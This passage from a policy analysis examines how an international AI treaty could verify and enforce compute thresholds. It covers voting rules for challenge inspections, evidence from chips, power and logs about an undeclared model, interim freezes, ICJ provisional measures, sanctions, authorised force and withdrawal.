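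| Nuclear test ban | Needs 30 votes out of 51 | 22 |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | Needs 8 votes out of 15 | 8 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Needs both members | 1 |

If the United States and China are the only members of the council in the last row, each can block an inspection of its own territory, and the draft has no recusal rule to prevent this. Each country would have its own inspectors at the other's declared sites, because the draft requires written approval from both for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The veto therefore matters most at undeclared sites, which challenge inspections are meant to reach.

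Recusal would leave the requesting state to decide alone. That is unacceptable for a finding of guilt but reasonable for an inspection, which only collects facts. The limit of 20 inspections a year would restrain a state that wanted to harass its rival.

Requiring joint approval of the inspectors gives the suspected state a second way to block a visit, since it could reject every name. The draft has the technical body keep lists of approved inspectors, which would solve the problem if approval were final. The chemical treaty has roughly this rule, as states can object to individual inspectors in advance but not after receiving notice of an inspection.

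Suppose again that a larger council has 41 members. Twelve, including State A, always support State A; nine, including State B, always oppose it; and the other 20 decide on the evidence. Under the chemical treaty's rule, neither State A nor State B votes. Even if all 20 uncommitted members joined State B's eight allies, they would have only 28 of the 31 votes needed to stop the inspection.

If the council instead required the same proportion of votes as the test ban, State A would need 25 votes, 13 of them from the uncommitted members. Its request would succeed about 90% of the time if it had good evidence with a 75% chance of persuading each of them, but only about 2% of the time if it had weak evidence with a 40% chance. State A will often have weak evidence about a model that State B's company uses only internally, and it wants an inspection to get better evidence. The chemical treaty's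 rule therefore suits an AI treaty better, even though it would let some poor requests through.

### Looking for Model M

Suppose the inspection goes ahead at the site where State A thinks 5,000 H100s trained M, and M has one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer them in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

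Under the chemical treaty's slowest timetable, State B would have 120 hours between notice and entry, enough to move the file 540 times. The 24 hours in the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow 108 moves, and even one hour would allow four. Shorter deadlines therefore can't ensure that inspectors find the file, and failing to find it would give them almost no evidence about whether M exists. They would learn more by asking what the site has been used for.

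The chips are the easiest thing to check. Housing 5,000 H100s takes 625 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 130 kg each and about 81 tonnes in total, so inspectors watching the exits would notice if many of them left. Thirty American inspectors did this for thirteen years under the INF Treaty, living beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watching every truck that came out, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. At a data centre, inspectors could also compare serial numbers with sales records and look at the cables between machines, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than answering customers' questions does. These checks would show whether the site could have trained M, but not whether it did.

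Power records can show when the chips were busy, and the electricity company should have its own copy. At 6 megawatts, eight weeks of work uses about 8,000 megawatt-hours. If State B bases its figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP for M's training compute on the chips working at half speed for six weeks instead of eight, inspectors can check the duration against the records. If State B says the chips ran for eight weeks at 37% of their rated speed, the records probably can't test that, because a chip can draw a lot of power while waiting for data. The records also don't show what the chips were computing.

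Inspectors need the logs for that. One useful check that Scher and colleagues list for declared sites is to rerun some of the recorded work and see whether the results match. Suppose the inspectors choose ten separate hours of the training run at random and repeat them, which takes ten of their 84 hours. They have an 89% chance of choosing at least one false hour if 20% of the log is false, but only a 40% chance if 5% is false. The test works only if the company has saved enough intermediate versions of the model to restart from. It can't detect work that is missing from the log, so inspectors would have to look for that by comparing the log with the power records.

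Staff can explain what the records leave out. Inspectors could ask engineers separately what they worked on in a given month and see whether their accounts agree. But chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff only with the inspected state's representatives present, and the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews about banned research. An engineer is unlikely to contradict the government in front of an official. The Syrian experts' help suggests that a private conversation in a safe country is more useful than many official interviews.

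Managed access under the chemical treaty would have to change for these checks. A chemical plant can cover a computer to protect secrets that have little to do with nerve gas, but in a data centre the computers are what inspectors need to examine. State B's staff could instead run agreed searches of the logs while the inspectors watch, and release only the total compute for a given period. Inspecting military sites would be harder still. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access at the most sensitive facilities, and State B might well keep its most capable model at one of those.

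The treaty would also need people able to do this work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

If the inspectors find nothing, State A shouldn't change its mind by much. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that State B has an undeclared covered model. If there is one, State A thinks there is a 50% chance that it was trained at the inspected site, and a 60% chance that inspectors at the right site would find evidence. The inspection then has only a 30% chance of detecting a real violation. After an empty search, the probability of a violation falls from 30% to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.70), or about 23%. If State A were sure of the site and the inspectors had a 90% chance of finding evidence there, the probability would fall to about 4%.

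State B would present either result as proof that it had fully complied. To limit this, the inspectors' report could state which periods and machines they checked and avoid any general verdict about State B. Proof that the site used more than 10^25 FLOP to train M would trigger the treaty's presumption, but somebody would still have to run the sealed tasks to find out whether M can solve 100 of them.

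### Automatic triggers

A challenge inspection happens only if a state requests one. The chemical weapons secretariat can't start an investigation itself, as its director-general reminded members in October 2025 (OPCW 2025). In June 2026, Uppsala University published a proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues that would remove this requirement. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any measurements that companies volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

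The calibration of the triggers has been left to later work, but false alarms could easily overwhelm the system. Suppose the network monitors 500 large data centres and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant ones each month. That makes about 60 false alarms a year. If two sites were hiding a banned training run and the network caught both, only about 3% of that year's alarms would be correct.

The inspectorate could probably handle the work. If each inspection took ten people two weeks, 60 inspections a year would need about 26 full-time inspectors, and the OPCW has around 100. The inspected countries might be less willing to accept that many. If half of the 500 sites were in one country, it would face about 30 mistaken inspections a year. Under the limit of 20 a year in the draft by Scher and colleagues, false alarms would use up the allowance by the end of August, and a state with a well-founded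 suspicion in September would have to wait until January. To stay within the limit, the network would have to flag fewer than 0.7% of innocent sites each month, and a rate just below that would leave no inspections for requests from states.

As with other weak evidence, an alarm should lead to a question to the operator before an inspection. The operator might explain that it had installed new cooling equipment or taken on a large customer, and provide supporting records. If honest operators could clear up nine in ten false alarms this way, about six inspections a year would remain worldwide. A dishonest operator could invent an explanation, but inspectors could check it later. The treaty could count automatic inspections separately, so that they didn't use up the allowance for inspections requested by states.

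The network would still depend on data from the countries it monitored. Power figures come from national grids, and a company with an undeclared model is unlikely to volunteer measurements. Automatic triggers also wouldn't get inspectors access. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded an inspection in North Korea based on its own findings as well as American satellite images, and North Korea still refused.

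## Duties while a case is open and after it is decided

Even if State B cooperates from the first day, a case about M will take weeks. The panel's timetable allowed 70 days, or 90 with an appeal. In that time State B's company can sell access to M, copy it to other data centres and train it further. It can also use M to write training text for another model. Suppose M uses 100 billion parameters for each token and runs on 5,000 H100s at a tenth of their rated speed, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. In 70 days M would generate about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as much text as DeepSeek used to train V3. By the time the panel ruled, a model that was not part of the complaint might have learned much of what M can do.

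RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to study two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at every kind of thinking. In its model, the threat of punishment deters cheating less as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish it. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to M. If State B expects to get what it wants from M before the ruling, a later penalty won't restrain it much, but duties that apply during the case might.

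### Three interim rules

A treaty could treat M as not covered until State A proves its case. This would burden an honest State B very little, but a dishonest one would gain from every week of delay because it could keep training M.

If the treaty instead treats M as covered until the panel clears it, State B has a strong reason to produce M and its logs quickly. But State A then gains from delay, at least if its own companies compete with M. Five consecutive accusations, each taking 70 days, would restrict State B's company for 350 days of the year even if all five failed.

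Both published drafts lean towards this second rule in places. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, a reported training run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Under Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators must switch off AI chips whenever the technical body can't get enough assurance that the chips aren't doing prohibited work. This requirement makes sense for a suspicious cluster with no other purpose, but it is harsh on a commercial data centre whose chips also serve hospitals and banks.

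A limited freeze falls between the two. The company could keep serving M's existing users, but couldn't offer M more widely, publish its weights, train it further or use its output to train other models. The company would also have to preserve its logs and M's intermediate versions. The secretariat would record the fingerprint of M's file so that State B couldn't later substitute another model.

A long freeze does little harm to State B if M already has plenty of customers, but if M is a week from launch, each day of delay is harmful, and State A could time its request to take advantage of this. State B could evade the freeze by using M's methods to start a new model under another name. To detect this, inspectors would have to monitor the company's chips as well as M's file.

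Whether a freeze is worthwhile depends on what it stops. Let H be the harm from leaving a covered model free during the case, and C the harm from freezing a model that turns out not to be covered. If there is a 30% chance that M is covered, a freeze makes sense when 0.3H is greater than 0.7C, or when H is more than about 2.3 times C. A ban on publishing M's weights probably meets this condition, because the company can publish them later if M is found not to be covered, but cutting off all of M's users might not.

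Under the treaty between State A and State B, the freeze could start automatically if the central estimate of M's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise, State A would have to persuade the panel that a freeze is necessary.

### What the International Court of Justice requires

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, can order provisional measures, which are temporary duties that apply until it decides a case. Lawyers argued for decades about whether states had to obey these orders, until the court ruled in the LaGrand case in 2001 that they are binding. The case concerned two German brothers on death row in the United States. The court had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay the second brother's execution, but Arizona executed him anyway.

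*The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) lists the five conditions that the court now normally applies. The table applies them to a request about M.

| Condition | What State A would have to show |
|---|---|
| The court appears to have authority over the case | The treaty lets the panel decide disputes about coverage |
| The rights claimed are plausible | There is real evidence that M may be above the threshold |
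| The measure is linked to those rights | A freeze protects State A's right to have M supervised |
| There is a risk of harm that a final ruling can't repair | Nobody can recall weights once the company publishes them |
| The risk is real and imminent | The company plans to release M soon, or is still training it |

A request for provisional measures must meet all five conditions. Judge Georg Nolte argued in a declaration (ICJ, 2024) that finding one condition missing is still not always enough for the court to reject a request. Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* criticises the court for discussing only some of the conditions in three recent cases. A treaty panel should probably address every condition in writing, because the losing state will look for signs of bias.

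States now request provisional measures much more often than they used to. By 1970 they had requested them in only 2 of 40 cases, and by March 2024 in 60 of 164. Saengkrai and Yüksel find that since LaGrand the court has granted fewer requests in full, especially in cases without fighting or an imminent threat to life. M's case would probably involve neither, so State A couldn't count on an order.

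A bigger problem is that states have failed to comply with the substance of the court's orders in about half of cases since 2001, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). Beamguard also puts compliance at about 50% and says it is declining. Russia, Israel and Myanmar all failed to comply with orders in cases about genocide, so a state seems least likely to obey when it cares most about what it has been ordered to stop. Yet states have always reported on their compliance when the court ordered them to. Myanmar sent twelve reports, totaling almost 1,600 pages, which the court published in January 2026. A rule that took effect the next month normally requires publication of such reports, although the court can decide otherwise if a party objects.

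A report is easy to write and can be misleading, so the perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it suggests that State B might hand over logs and fingerprints during a case even if it refused to stop training M. The treaty should require both the disclosure and the halt in training, and specify the report's contents so that an inspector can check them later.

In an older case, France ignored the court's interim order and finished its nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. Australia and New Zealand had asked the court to stop the tests on 9 May 1973. France said that the court had no authority and stayed away. On 22 June the judges voted 8 to 6 for the order in Australia's case. The ICJ's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France) (Interim Protection)* (1973) required Australia and France to avoid aggravating the dispute, and France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive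 fallout on Australia.

The ICJ (1974) recorded Australia's complaint that France had carried out two more series of tests, in the summers of 1973 and 1974. By September 1974 the French foreign minister had reportedly said that France's technology was advanced enough to test underground. The court then accepted French statements that the atmospheric tests were over and held that it had nothing left to decide. State B could likewise keep training M while the case was open and, once it had the model it wanted, promise to stop.

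Orders would also have to come faster. Australia waited 44 days for its order. In South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza, the court took 28 days, which the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *ICJ Rules Israel Must Take Immediate Measures to Protect Palestinians in Gaza* calls a quick turnaround. In 28 days, 5,000 H100s running at half their rated speed can perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. An AI treaty could start a short freeze, perhaps of 14 days, as soon as the secretariat accepts a request as complete. The panel would decide during the freeze whether to extend it.

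### Why a freeze fails once the weights are public

None of this works if the company has already published M's weights. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download the one-terabyte file in a little over two hours. State B can order its company to take the file down, but it can't remove copies in other countries, and some of their owners will train the model further.

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the two models that Scher and colleagues place slightly above their 10^24 limit, both have public weights. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it can still limit what large data centres do with such models. The If Anyone Builds It draft, for example, caps further training of models that predate it.

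The ban on publication therefore matters more than the rest of the freeze. It should begin when State B receives the request, since State B might otherwise publish M at once to make the case pointless. Publishing M after then should count as a breach, whatever M scores.

Governments may now be better able to enforce such a ban on their own companies. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials using export controls to decide which models companies may release, and China moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Both governments are acting for their own security, but they could use the same powers to enforce a treaty. With fewer public models, however, State A could test fewer without asking.

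### What follows from a finding of coverage

If the panel decided that M is covered, State B would first have to make a late declaration, with M's training records, its test results and a list of the places that hold copies. M would then come under whatever supervision the treaty requires for declared models.

Penalties should depend on why State B didn't declare M. An honest mistake is quite likely if M is close to the threshold. If M solves 104 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 7, a single test will put it below 100 about 26% of the time. If it averages 120, that happens only about once in 600 tests. Poor elicitation can also lower a score, so the panel would need to see how State B tested M before deciding whether to believe State B.

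Harsh penalties for mistakes discourage a state from admitting one. One could still argue for treating every failure to declare as a breach, because other states face the same risk from M whatever State B intended, intentions are hard to prove, and forgiving mistakes gives states a reason to test carelessly. In a related case, the If Anyone Builds It draft sensibly requires a state that discovers a training run above the limit to report and halt it, and allows the run to resume only with the agency's approval. For secret research, Scher and colleagues similarly want each country to have a secure channel for reporting inadvertent discoveries.

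The size of the penalties matters too. Suppose hiding M is worth $100 million to State B, which has a 30% chance of being caught. The penalty for concealment must then exceed about $333 million to deter State B. If the treaty sets the penalty at $350 million, hiding M would cost State B an average of $105 million in penalties, so if it has already missed the deadline, it will disclose M only if doing so costs less than that. Governments won't value a model like M purely in money, but they will make the same comparison.

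An honest error near the threshold should therefore count as a failure that State B must correct, but it should carry no penalty if State B tested M to an agreed minimum standard, kept the records, and declared M promptly once it learned the true score. A state that altered its logs or hid a better result should face the full penalty, even if M is only one task above the threshold.

### Sanctions, retaliation and force

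If State B refuses to declare M after losing the case, someone has to impose serious consequences. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangements the United States and China reached in September 2026 have no means of enforcement. Older treaties and the published drafts differ widely in how much enforcement they provide for.

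| Rules | Who decides | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | The conference of all the parties | Recommended collective measures, or referral to the United Nations |
| World Trade Organization | All members, unless everyone rejects the request | Trade retaliation equal to the harm |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XI | The executive council | A recommendation to take protective actions |
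| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | Any party with credible evidence | Military force |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties can suspend a state's rights, as they did with Syria's vote in 2021. If a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, they can recommend collective measures such as sanctions. They must take the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The suspension didn't make Assad disclose his hidden munitions, and a veto in the Security Council can block stronger measures.

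Trade retaliation doesn't need the Security Council. If the losing state hasn't complied within a reasonable period, often many months, the winner can ask permission to withdraw trade benefits of equal value. Permission is almost automatic, and arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount. In 1999 the United States won the right to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year over the hormone ban. The EU accepted the retaliation and kept the ban. State B would surely find it easier to do the same for a model it considers vital. Arbitrators would also struggle to value the harm from an undeclared model, and retaliation doesn't compensate for harm done before the deadline to comply.

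Under Article XI(3) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council can require more monitoring, restrict a state's AI activities, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions. Making M give up hardware seems the best fit, because M would lose the means of repeating the violation. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues quote, 5,000 H100s would cost about $156 million. That loss alone wouldn't deter the concealment in the example above, so the council would need to combine measures.

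Protective actions under Article XII include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a state should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that acts must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or seek regime change. The other parties agree not to treat a proper action as aggression, and the council reviews each one.

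Scher and colleagues put the threat in writing, though similar treaties leave it implicit. They think the agreement can't work without deterrence, and that a threat deters better when everyone understands it. Writing it down also let them include limits on its use. They add that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

This is a serious argument, since states have attacked suspected weapons programmes without any such clause. But the limits are weaker than they look. Almost any dispute about a fast-moving AI project is time-sensitive, and a state needs only credible evidence to act, not a finding from the council. The council reviews the attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack because the council has two members and works by consensus. The legal basis is also disputed. The draft relies on the right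 of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it permits striking first.

If the treaty authorises force, a mistaken finding also does much more harm. Even panels that are right about coverage 95% of the time will sometimes be wrong. State B can tolerate extra monitoring until somebody corrects the mistake, but nobody can reverse an airstrike that kills workers at a data centre. Experts who know that their report might lead to a strike may demand near-certainty and let real violations pass.

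The If Anyone Builds It version increases this danger. Its Article II treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as aimed at superintelligence, which is a condition for protective actions. A company that miscounted and trained a model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would meet that condition, although an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. It would be safer to bar states from using a coverage finding as grounds for force. To use force, a state would need a separate finding that the other state was knowingly continuing and that the danger was imminent.

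### Abusive accusations

A state can make a wrong accusation in good faith. If State A requests a case whenever it sees a 30% chance of a violation, seven in ten of its honest requests will fail. Penalizing it for all of those would stop it from raising concerns early, when they are most useful. The treaty should penalize a state only if it invented evidence, hid facts that cleared State B, or repeated a rejected claim with nothing new.

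Articles X and XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues set no penalty for a baseless accusation. A state can complain that protective actions were misused, and the council can respond as it would to any other violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets its council consider charging a state for an inspection if the state abused its right to request one.

An interim freeze makes abuse more tempting, since State A can benefit from the freeze even if it loses the case. Saengkrai and Yüksel report that the ICJ's president, Yuji Iwasawa, has warned states against using provisional measures as a litigation tactic. The court can also misjudge an honest request. According to Beamguard, it ordered measures against Russia in 2022 at Ukraine's request and later found that it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims.

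If a freeze costs State B's company $2 million a day, a 70-day case costs it $140 million. If the panel finds abuse, State A could owe that sum and lose its right to an automatic freeze for the next two years. Losing that right may deter a rich state more than the payment would. If State A made an honest mistake, a common fund could cover part of the company's losses, so that a small country could still afford to accuse a large one.

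### Leaving the treaty

State B can always withdraw instead. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires twelve months' notice, twice as long as the INF Treaty required, and lets each country judge for itself whether its supreme interests justify leaving. During those twelve months, the departing state must help the agency ensure that the state can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After withdrawing, it can still be a target of protective actions.

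These terms would remove most of the advantage of leaving, but a state that leaves to keep M is unlikely to surrender the chips that run it. Without inspectors on site, 5,000 H100s could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP during the notice period. The freeze and the inspectors' access should therefore continue until that period ends. Under the general law of treaties, withdrawal doesn't cancel obligations a state has already incurred, so the panel could finish the case and publish its finding about M.

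The possibility of withdrawal limits how harsh the penalties can be. If State B would be worse off declaring M late than leaving the treaty, it will leave, and State A will lose both the declaration and the inspectors. Both drafts discourage leaving, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty. That would hurt a country that imports its chips much more than one that can make its own.
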